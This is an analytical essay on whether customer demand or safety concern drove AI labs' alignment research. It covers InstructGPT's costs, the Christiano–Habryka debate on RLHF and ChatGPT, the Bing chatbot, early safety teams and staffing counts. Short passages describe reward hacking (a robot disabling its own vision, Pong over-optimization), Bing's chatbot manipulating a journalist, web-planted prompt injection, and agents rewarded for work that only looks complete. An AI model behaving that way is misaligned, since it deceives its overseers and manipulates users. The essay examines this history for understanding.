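Mixing in the original text eliminated the loss on reading comprehension, turned a loss on common sense into a gain, and recovered most of the loss on the other two tests. It recovered less when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, on reading with arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the version after reinforcement learning scored 13.1, and the version with the original text mixed in scored only 15.2. In experiments on the smallest model, the team tried strengthening the drift penalty instead, but even a hundredfold increase did not restore the lost scores.

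Most customers would hardly have noticed the alignment tax, because it affected kinds of tasks they seldom requested. Mixing in the original training text made little difference to the labellers' preferences. On the tasks customers did request, training with human feedback improved the model's performance.

OpenAI wrote that developers are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make a model worse at tasks people care about. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to reduce this "alignment tax" partly because they worried that a high tax would give the builders of very capable AI a reason to leave it unaligned. People who feared advanced AI therefore had their own motive for making alignment commercially attractive and limiting the performance lost to it.

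### What it cost

Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. Training the original GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and the full version with reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6%. OpenAI described this as less than 2% of the computation and data used to train GPT-3.

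These figures cover only the final training runs, not the labellers' wages or the failed experiments. The researchers stated that data collection and experimental runs together also cost only a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. But Lambert estimates that developing a modern training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the last few runs.

The team concluded from the labellers' preferences that RLHF had done more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. Because RLHF also cost little, they inferred that spending more on aligning existing models was, for the time being, "more cost-effective than training larger models". Customers also benefit if a small model can replace a large one, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

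OpenAI claimed only that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 on its own customers' language tasks. That limit matters because InstructGPT scored well below the largest GPT-3 on all four tests in the table, including translation, where it scored 27.7 against 39.9. Labellers liked its answers better because it attempted what they had asked for, although it was the less able model.

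The comparison also cannot show that a company should keep moving money from model size to alignment. It measures the benefit of going from no human feedback to some, which is probably the largest gain available, and spending the same amount again might achieve much less. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts. If so, a more capable starting model has more abilities for alignment training to unlock, and a lab that believed the result had good reason to pay for both rather than choose between them.

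### Alignment research reaches the product

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The company had pursued that research for several years, including in a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Customers had been able to try a test version of InstructGPT since early 2021, so the commercial use of alignment began about a year before the announcement. The first test version had learned only from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

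OpenAI's alignment research was several years old before any customer could buy its results, which is evidence against the idea that customer demand created it, at least under the narrow definition of demand. The timing doesn't settle whether demand enlarged the programme after 2021. A company has some interest in presenting a product improvement as the result of long-term safety work, but the alignment team did lead the project. Leike and his fellow team lead Ryan Lowe wrote the announcement, which ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

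Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they worked on a commercial model because RLHF was a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more intelligent than people, and because testing on real products quickly showed them what worked. They admitted that this approach does not directly address problems that appear only with those more intelligent systems. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Axios that following operators' intentions would matter more as AI systems became more powerful and took on more responsibility. Neither he nor the researchers cited better sales as a reason, though the researchers plainly knew that the models were going to customers.

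According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the models on the API were trained on the same human feedback as those in the paper, using a "similar but slightly different training method". This makes it harder to credit the commercial effect to the paper's exact procedure. The improvement that customers saw can be attributed more confidently to the labellers' rankings and demonstrations than to PPO.

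### Post-training by 2026

RLHF is now one part of a much longer process. Lambert divides post-training into fine-tuning on demonstrations, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last, a program checks the answer, for example by running code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution, so training needs no model of human preferences. Preference training has also changed, with methods such as direct preference optimization that don't need a separate reward model.

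The scale of this training has grown greatly. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 that Lambert worked on, used about a million demonstrations, compared with about 13,000 for InstructGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, about 5% of what it had used to train the underlying model. Lambert reports that this share has been rising since. Several developers now train separate specialist models for different skills, then train one final model to imitate them. The makers of Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and Nvidia used more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

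Developers also train agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks in many steps. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, the hard part is reliably checking what the agent did at each step, since training may otherwise reward work that only looks complete. Developers had a similar problem earlier with reward models.

Lambert expects people to see RLHF as the step that led labs to invest in reinforcement learning for large models generally. If he is right, part of the commercial return on early alignment research has come from methods that teach models to write code and solve math problems without using human preferences.

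## Was human feedback what made ChatGPT sell?

The InstructGPT study showed that paid labellers preferred answers from a model trained on human feedback, but it could not explain why the public took to ChatGPT ten months later. By then OpenAI had a stronger underlying model and had put it on a free web page where anyone could chat with it. If those changes account for most of ChatGPT's success, the product-demand explanation loses its best example.

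By January 2023 people who knew the research well were arguing about whether human feedback had made ChatGPT sell. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his years of work on RLHF at OpenAI against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum. Neither was neutral, because Christiano would bear less responsibility for the AI boom if RLHF had little commercial effect, and Habryka had spent two years telling people that it would have a large one.

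### Christiano's case

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations) worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that someone would develop it anyway.

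Habryka replied that this was a strange thing to write just after ChatGPT. Christiano answered that other differences from earlier models were much more important. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the person using it, while its earlier models served mainly developers. Far more people could try it. Most people had also missed the progress since GPT-3, or had never noticed how good GPT-3 was, so the public discovered several years of improvement at once. He thought people would have realized how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He expected that the effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on examples of good dialogue.

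Other commenters disagreed, based on their own experience. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model, and found its conversation unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released a few days earlier, but more annoying to use. These are individual users' impressions, though the second suggests that a chat page was not an improvement for everyone.

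### Habryka's case

Habryka first claimed that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That was too strong, because OpenAI had improved the underlying model considerably in between, as Christiano pointed out, and had already sold InstructGPT.

Habryka's argument about control was better. Training a chatbot by imitation requires people to produce examples of the right behaviour, including responses to every kind of provocation. Habryka thought this would have been much more laborious than RLHF, where people only have to recognise a good answer. He also thought that keeping a chatbot from making controversial remarks had been the biggest problem for earlier products. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the blog Astral Codex Ten described how journalists try to trick each new corporate chatbot into saying something offensive. OpenAI was relying on RLHF to avoid that.

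Christiano disagreed that imitation gives a developer less control. He replied that written examples specify the desired behaviour more finely than ratings do, and that OpenAI had surely used them for ChatGPT as well. He conceded that supervised fine-tuning gives worse results, but he thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about what would have happened if safety researchers had not worked on RLHF. Habryka observed that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic, which had one, because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was more than two years, which strengthens his point. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement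 learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have done this work or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it sped up commercialization. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

### Ten billion dollars

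Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called the estimate totally unreasonable and asked for the numbers behind it.

Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, counting what large companies spent internally. He guessed that this total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on which products took off. Multiplying these gives

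$200–500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50–125 billion

of investment that depended on products. ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of this to be worth $10 billion, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano had objected that if every important event received this much credit, the total would far exceed 100%. He then corrected his own objection. The variances from independent causes add up to the total variance, and variance is the square of the typical deviation. If investment typically deviates by $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000. A cause that moves investment by $10 billion contributes 10², or 100, which is only 1% of the total. There is room for a hundred such causes, so ChatGPT could have had a $10 billion effect and still left room for other causes.

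Christiano and Habryka mostly stopped disagreeing about money once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment. Ten billion dollars is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree" to an increase of that size.

The totals themselves were guesses. Another commenter calculated that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, paying salaries of $300,000 and spending two dollars on equipment for every dollar of pay, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought it more likely that the four companies invested $50 billion combined. If so, Habryka's starting figure was much too high, and the same method would produce a lower dollar estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

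Habryka and Christiano agreed on the effect of ChatGPT, but Christiano never accepted Habryka's claim that RLHF was responsible for at least half of it. That share would be $5 billion or more, or at least 1 to 2.5% of a year's investment by Habryka's totals.

They still differed on how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Christiano estimated that the release had brought it forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka thought the extra money would go disproportionately to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, so he guessed that it would speed things up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. The number of weeks matters a great deal for whether Christiano should regret his work, but it does little to explain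 why labs paid for safety teams, which depends more on how well ChatGPT would have sold without RLHF.

### How far supervised tuning goes

The closest comparison is between two of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model-written answers that people rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, as in the InstructGPT paper. Christiano had seen direct comparisons of the two that suggested a "real but modest" improvement. This may overstate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that training data might differ between models, and commenters suspected other improvements too.

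This comparison is between two ways of using human feedback, since people's ratings also determined what text-davinci-002 learned to imitate. Commenters noticed that some people used "RLHF" for any training based on human feedback, while others meant only reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano's argument is strong if RLHF has the narrower meaning, but text-davinci-002 is hardly a counterexample to the broader claim that people's judgements of answers helped sell the product.

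Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter argued that tests on ordinary tasks reveal little about how a model behaves with hostile users, which is what a large company with a reputation to protect worries about. Another guessed that RLHF improved a model's good answers only a little but did more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on the bad ones. This would reconcile Christiano's claim that the difference was modest with Habryka's that it mattered commercially. How much bad answers matter depends on the customer, though. A further reply pointed out that someone who asks for five drafts and keeps the best doesn't much care about the worst.

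Other products give Christiano some support. The first test version of InstructGPT used no reinforcement learning. A commenter on Christiano's post mentioned CharacterAI, a popular service for talking to invented characters, which seemed to rely mostly on prompts and fine-tuning on role-play, although its developers might have used RLHF in the underlying models. In an explanation of how RLHF works, Huyen (2023) writes that a developer could skip any of the three training stages (text prediction, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF), but that all three together work best.

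Developers have kept using preference training even where they have far more supervised data than OpenAI had in 2022. The Tülu 3 recipe that Lambert describes still added direct preference optimization after training on about a million demonstrations, so its developers evidently thought preference training was worth its cost. A technique can easily be worth its cost without being the reason a product sells. Still, the continued use of preference training fits Christiano's prediction that the method would become more important over time.

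### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft seemed to run the missing experiment in February 2023, when it opened its Bing chatbot to the public. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, could search the web. It told a journalist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) treated this as a sign that software able to learn manipulation already existed, though the title also shows how much interest the product attracted.

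Habryka thought Microsoft had trained Bing chat with the best available alternative to RLHF, and described the result as "economically unviable". His source was the writer Gwern Branwen, who had suggested in a comment on another LessWrong post, *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, that Microsoft had taken a version of GPT-4 without RLHF and hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that this was close to some of his own suspicions, but he called it speculation.

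Branwen then collected evidence and inferred that the February model had probably lacked RLHF. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI for the model, had publicly described its preparation in detail. She mentioned fine-tuning, a program that simulated thousands of harmful conversations, and classifiers to detect the bad ones, but not reinforcement learning. On March 1 Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, said that a new control for choosing the chatbot's style switched between "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", among other changes. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a version of GPT-4 that needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses.

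The February model probably had not received the training OpenAI gave ChatGPT. Branwen regarded this as confirmed, but Bird's silence is weak evidence, Parakhin's remark is ambiguous, and the newspaper's sources mentioned more training without saying what kind.

Even if Branwen is right, the missing RLHF may not have caused the behaviour. Parakhin blamed long conversations, in which the model lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next line instead of answering. Some users were also planting text on the web for Bing to find, an attack ChatGPT did not face because it had no web search. One participant in the debate with Christiano thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Bing often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without reinforcement learning, did not.

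Habryka admitted that poor data might be the explanation, but offered to bet that Bing's failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to repair it with more supervised training and no RLHF. Microsoft never ran that test, since the models Parakhin described in March included some with RLHF. Its use of RLHF somewhat supports Habryka's prediction that Microsoft would need the method, but Microsoft changed the prompts and the fine-tuning at the same time.

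Microsoft's decision to keep the chatbot running also counts against "unviable". For a while, the company limited conversations to five exchanges a session and 50 a day. When Parakhin asked his followers whether to relax the limits slightly, 94% of the 64 who voted wanted them relaxed more than that. These voters were enthusiasts, and an advertiser might have felt differently. Still, the immediate effect of poor alignment was shorter conversations. That was a real loss for a product meant for conversation, but it left Microsoft with something to sell.

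OpenAI's warning weakens the product-demand explanation more. Microsoft had a commercial reason to wait for better alignment training and released the chatbot anyway. Branwen suspected that Microsoft wanted to release AI search before Google did. If so, competition for customers reduced the alignment work that went into the product, at least at first.

### If Christiano is right

If a chatbot trained only on good dialogues would have sold nearly as well as ChatGPT, then RLHF did not rescue an otherwise unsellable product, and such a rescue cannot explain why labs funded safety teams. Customers would still have wanted a model that did what they asked, which is alignment as defined here, and training on good dialogues would have provided much of it. But an ordinary product team can commission those dialogues, so strong demand for alignment would not by itself have given labs a reason to employ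 people who worried about advanced AI.

A weaker version of the explanation still holds. RLHF cost so little that even a modest improvement in the product would have paid for it, so a manager could reasonably have expanded the team responsible. Many people in 2023 also shared Habryka's impression that RLHF had been decisive for ChatGPT's success, and an executive who agreed would have had a commercial motive for hiring alignment researchers even if Christiano was correct.

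Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered is a kind of demand-pull theory, since it implies that the market could have produced the method without a safety team, only later. By his account, he and his colleagues were doing the work "before it was a big deal commercially" and wanted it early so that they could move on to harder alignment problems. Habryka's position gives demand an even smaller role in the origin of the research. If RLHF was worth billions and the labs most interested in commercial progress had still not built it, then it came from people with other motives rather than from the prospect of sales.

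## Safety teams that existed before there were products

DeepMind and OpenAI both had people working on safety by 2016, six years before ChatGPT, when neither company sold a language model. If commercial demand created the safety teams, they should be no older than the labs' products, or at least the labs' realistic plans for products.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was worried about advanced AI in the company's early days. In a 2011 interview, as TIME later recounted, he estimated a 50% chance that someone would build a machine as intelligent as a person by 2028. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He thought the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within about a year of reaching human level might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

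Legg doubted, however, that safety research could achieve much yet. He expected abstract analysis to be shaky until people knew how a human-level system would work, and he thought the main obstacle to reducing the risk was cultural rather than financial. This may be why no public record of a safety group appears until several years later, even though a founder held such strong views.

DeepMind had little to sell when Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $400–650 million. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* listed simulations, e-commerce and games as the first commercial uses of its technology. Techyes' *Googles deepmind acquisition might be about search not robots* repeated a report that DeepMind's earlier projects included a recommendation system for online shopping and some image-related work. Shoppers can ignore a bad recommendation,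 so products like these gave DeepMind no obvious reason to study alignment.

After the sale, DeepMind worked largely for its owner, for example by helping Google cut its electricity bill. In 2015 it also agreed with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to develop an app for managing clinical tasks. An app for organising tasks does not raise the question of how an AI system learns its goals, even though hospitals care a great deal about safety.

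DeepMind reportedly made the sale conditional on a joint ethics board that would set rules for what Google could do with the technology. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. If Google had expected such oversight to make its products more valuable, DeepMind would have had little need to insist. But a board is not a research team, and a promise to create one is easy to make. Google did set up the board, though outsiders did not know what it did.

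The safety group is better evidence because it employed researchers. In 2016 it recruited Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega and Jan Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI. Business Insider could not establish when the group had started, so it may have started earlier. Krakovna had been an engineer at Google, but she had cofounded the Future of Life Institute, which aims to reduce threats to human survival. Leike was an associate of an Oxford institute led by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger of advanced AI widely known.

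Leike described his research problems as "orthogonal to capability", meaning that solving them would not in itself make AI more powerful. One was how to design or learn a good objective function, the formal goal a system is trained to achieve. InstructGPT's reward model was later one answer, and it did make the product more useful. Leike evidently did not regard his research as product development when he joined DeepMind.

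### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and had no commercial product until it opened its API in June 2020. Its researchers were writing about safety within months. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had six authors, including OpenAI's John Schulman, whose team Paul Christiano later credited with building ChatGPT. Three of the others worked at Google Brain, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Christiano, had moved to OpenAI by March 2017.

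The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine learning systems. It describes five research problems and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- *Reward hacking.* Rewarded for finding no mess, the robot switches off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* People cannot check every decision, so from only occasional answers the robot has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones.
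- *Safe exploration.* The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* Habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The proposed solutions were a long way from any product. To discourage side effects, for instance, a designer might penalize a robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start. A robot trained this way would also try to stop people from moving the furniture. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful if the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

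Amodei and colleagues avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these encouraged needless speculation. They wrote that anticipating safety problems would help the field build "increasingly useful, relevant, and important AI systems", which a manager could have read as an argument for better products. But they were mainly concerned with machines that act on their own. They thought systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential to cause harm. They do not seem to have expected chatbots to be the first large market for alignment.

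### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a charitable funder worried about advanced AI, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread over three years. This was nearly four-fifths of what Musk gave in total, and the three years ended shortly before the API opened. OpenAI had first approached the funder about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger partnership, in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with another board member. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do.

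Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence rather than from the work it would fund. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best combined advanced research with an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. It also hoped that a close relationship would make safety research more respectable and improve career options for people who wanted to do it.

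The grant gave OpenAI a financial reason, unrelated to customers, to do safety work. A lab that wanted Open Philanthropy's support would have been wise to employ safety researchers whatever its leaders believed. This was a kind of demand, but it came from donors who feared the technology, so it supports the conviction explanation. It is hard to tell how much safety research the grant produced, because OpenAI could spend the money on anything and most of its work at the time was on advancing AI in general.

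The funder and the lab also had close ties. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They make the grant poor evidence of an independent endorsement of OpenAI's safety work, but they suggest that a small circle of people with the same worry were both funding and doing the early research.

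### Learning from human preferences in 2017

Three months after the grant, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the method that OpenAI later adapted for InstructGPT. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic worked at DeepMind.

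Reinforcement learning had worked best where a programmer could write down the reward, such as the score in a game, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg. A simplified reward may produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues connected this difficulty with recent concerns about misalignment, citing Bostrom and *Concrete Problems*. They thought that being able to communicate people's real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. They also gave a reason based on usefulness, writing that it would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

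In their method, a person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A reward model gives every moment in a clip a score, and the total for the clip takes the place of an answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula that InstructGPT later used. Because people make mistakes, the team assumed a 10% chance that any given choice was random. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

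P(first preferred) = 0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05

The 0.05 represents the half of the random choices that would favor the first clip. The prediction stays between 5% and 95% however large the difference in scores, so a single careless answer cannot distort the reward model too badly.

While people compared clips, the program practised against the current reward model and produced new clips for them to judge. The experiments showed that this had to continue throughout training. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start, a program playing the table-tennis game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. OpenAI later used a penalty in InstructGPT to limit this kind of over-optimization, of which the *Pong* result was an early case.

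The team first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which it hid from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. People's comparisons were half to fully as efficient as those a computer generated from the true reward.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game *Enduro*, human feedback worked better than the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In *Qbert* the program never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The team ran each experiment with human feedback only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

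The method also taught skills for which no reward existed. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips repeatedly and land upright. With 800 comparisons, they trained another robot to move forward on one leg.

All of this was cheap. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, usually taking three to five seconds per comparison. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated about $36 for five hours of work at the American minimum wage and about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the feedback much further had little point, since it already cost about as much as the computing.

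"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described a way to teach a machine something that nobody can program, for around $60. The method had obvious commercial potential, and the paper called its results a step towards practical applications. Still, neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had a product waiting for it. The robots existed only in simulation, and there was no business in playing old video games. The two rival labs also published the method together and in detail, which they had less reason to do if they expected to sell it. OpenAI did not make InstructGPT the default model for its customers until January 2022, more than four years later.

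The safety researchers built on existing work on learning from people's judgements. They cited academic research going back to 2009 and acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. They made the approach efficient enough to use with large neural networks on much more complex tasks. The earlier work lends some support to Christiano's later argument that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, but it doesn't suggest that customers were behind it, since nobody was selling a product based on those experiments either.

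### Anthropic before Claude

Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 and released Claude to the public in March 2023, so they paid safety researchers for about two years without a public product. This is weaker evidence than the early work at DeepMind and OpenAI, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for months by 2021 and Anthropic's founders knew that people would pay for a language model. They had also forecast enormous models that somebody would have to pay for, though Amodei may well be right that they had no idea how they would make money.

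For part of the two years, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude that it could have sold. According to the *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. If so, Anthropic's caution failed to prevent the race it was meant to avoid. Mallaby concludes that the incentives to release models gradually "crumbled" once consumers embraced ChatGPT.

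### Could the labs have anticipated the market?

Acemoglu and Linn found that drug companies do research for markets a decade or more away, whereas OpenAI's safety work began only about four years before its first product. Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, which had little to sell, so it must have expected a great deal from the company.

But Google could have expected AI to be valuable without expecting the same of safety research. Reports at the time of the sale suggested that DeepMind's staff would report to Jeff Dean, one of Google's leading search engineers, which points to an interest in better search results. Anticipated demand could have created the safety teams only if someone who controlled a budget had predicted that customers would pay for alignment. The closest evidence for such a prediction is the remark about useful systems in *Concrete Problems* and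 the hope for practical applications in the 2017 paper. Both came from researchers who already worked on safety and had good reason to present it as useful, since many of their colleagues thought the subject was science fiction.

Recruitment is a more plausible business motive, though probably not for the earliest years. Legg told TIME that he often brought up the arrival of human-level AI and its risks to see how people reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He thought it important that people were comfortable thinking beyond what was then possible. Talk of danger would have put off more researchers than it attracted when most of them reacted that way, though it could have helped Legg find the few who shared his concerns.

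A few years later, the same concerns were bringing people to OpenAI. Many of them seem to have taken ordinary engineering jobs there rather than joining a safety team, and a substantial number left with Amodei to found Anthropic. Visible safety work could therefore help a lab competing for scarce talent to recruit throughout the company, including the people who made its models more powerful. The work would have been worth funding even if nobody bought the results. The recruiting benefit would have disappeared if the recruits had stopped believing AI was dangerous.

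The early teams were also too small to reveal much about their companies' priorities. Business Insider's article named three recruits at DeepMind. OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members at the end of 2020, not counting the people who worked on interpretability. A few salaries were a trivial expense for Google, and a manager with no interest in the subject might have approved them to keep a founder happy. People who feared AI could start a team that small with or without a donor's help. They needed far more money to build a safety staff of 200, and the labs already had customers by the time they asked for it.

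## Safety staffing at the labs from 2020 to 2025

If revenue from customers paid for larger safety teams, the teams should have grown with the labs' sales, with most new posts in work that improves the product. The labs do not publish regular counts of their safety staff, so testing this means combining remarks by employees, estimates by outsiders and one figure given in court. These figures cover different groups of people, and two OpenAI figures from within about a year of each other differ by a factor of 13.

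### The dated counts

The earliest safety staffing figures for OpenAI came from its employees. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, of the staff working on AGI safety (keeping future, more general systems from causing catastrophes). Later that year, AI News reported the size of OpenAI's safety systems team when its head, Lilian Weng, was leaving. Google DeepMind's main long-term safety team described its growth in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024). McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, made an outside estimate of the safety staff at about 70 organisations. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the numbers from Olson's newspaper column on safety headcounts.

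| Date | Lab | Count | Whom it covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | OpenAI | 7 | Main alignment team, without interpretability | An OpenAI employee |
| Mid-2022 | OpenAI | About 30 | Alignment researchers on all teams | An OpenAI employee |
| Early 2024 | OpenAI | About 30 | Staff on AGI safety | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | About 16 | Staff on AGI safety | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
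| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | 30 to 50 | Long-term safety team, without staff on present-day safety | A team member, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* |
| November 2024 | OpenAI | Over 80 | Safety systems team | AI News |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 15 | Full-time technical safety staff | McAleese |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 30 | Full-time technical safety staff | McAleese |
| 2025 | Anthropic | 40 | Full-time technical safety staff | McAleese |
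| March 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | About 373 | Full-time safety staff, undefined | Olson, in Mentat |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | About 200 | All safety groups, including policy and investigations | Kolter, in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* |

### Long-term research and guardrails at OpenAI

OpenAI's alignment staff grew a lot before ChatGPT. By mid-2022 about 30 of its researchers worked on alignment, while about 100 worked on making models more capable and 15 on policy. The 30 belonged to more than one team, so comparing them with the seven people counted in 2020 overstates the growth. But three of those seven had left, so at least 26 of the 30 were additions.

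The staffing increase came while InstructGPT was reaching customers, as the product-demand explanation predicts. But managers may have had other reasons for it. OpenAI's leaders were telling staff at the time that safety work had to grow, and some of the alignment researchers were working on how to supervise models more capable than people, although no customer had such models.

After ChatGPT's release, the growth in OpenAI's safety staff was in a different kind of job. According to Kokotajlo, about 30 people worked on AGI safety in early 2024, and departures had cut that to about 16 by August. Weng took charge of a new safety systems team in 2023, and by November 2024 it employed more than 80 scientists, researchers and policy experts. Kolter described the team's work as guardrails, which limit what a model will do, and evaluations, which test how it behaves.

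Kokotajlo's 30 people were a different group from the 30 of mid-2022, which included people aligning models that OpenAI was already selling. He had also left unhappy with the company's direction and may have defined the group narrowly. McAleese arrived at almost the same number a year later, though he could have seen Kokotajlo's. It seems safe to conclude that the group working on future dangers did not grow in any lasting way while the company grew several times larger.

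In an interview eight months after ChatGPT's release, Jan Leike said OpenAI was "hiring a lot of people" for a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems by mid-2027 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). No customer could use that research, so the hiring counts against the narrow version of the product-demand explanation. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

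### Google DeepMind's growth

Google DeepMind's long-term safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, making it about 1.9 times as large after roughly 20 months. If it had 30 to 50 members at the end of that period, it had 16 to 26 at the start and added 14 to 24. OpenAI's safety systems team took on several times as many people over roughly the same period.

Google nearly doubled the DeepMind team after ChatGPT's release, although most of the team did not work on products and customers would hardly notice its work. The count leaves out Gemini Safety, a separate team that trains Google's current models to behave safely. When a reader of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* suggested that the team concentrate on defences it could test on today's models, a member replied that doing only that would slow its research roughly tenfold.

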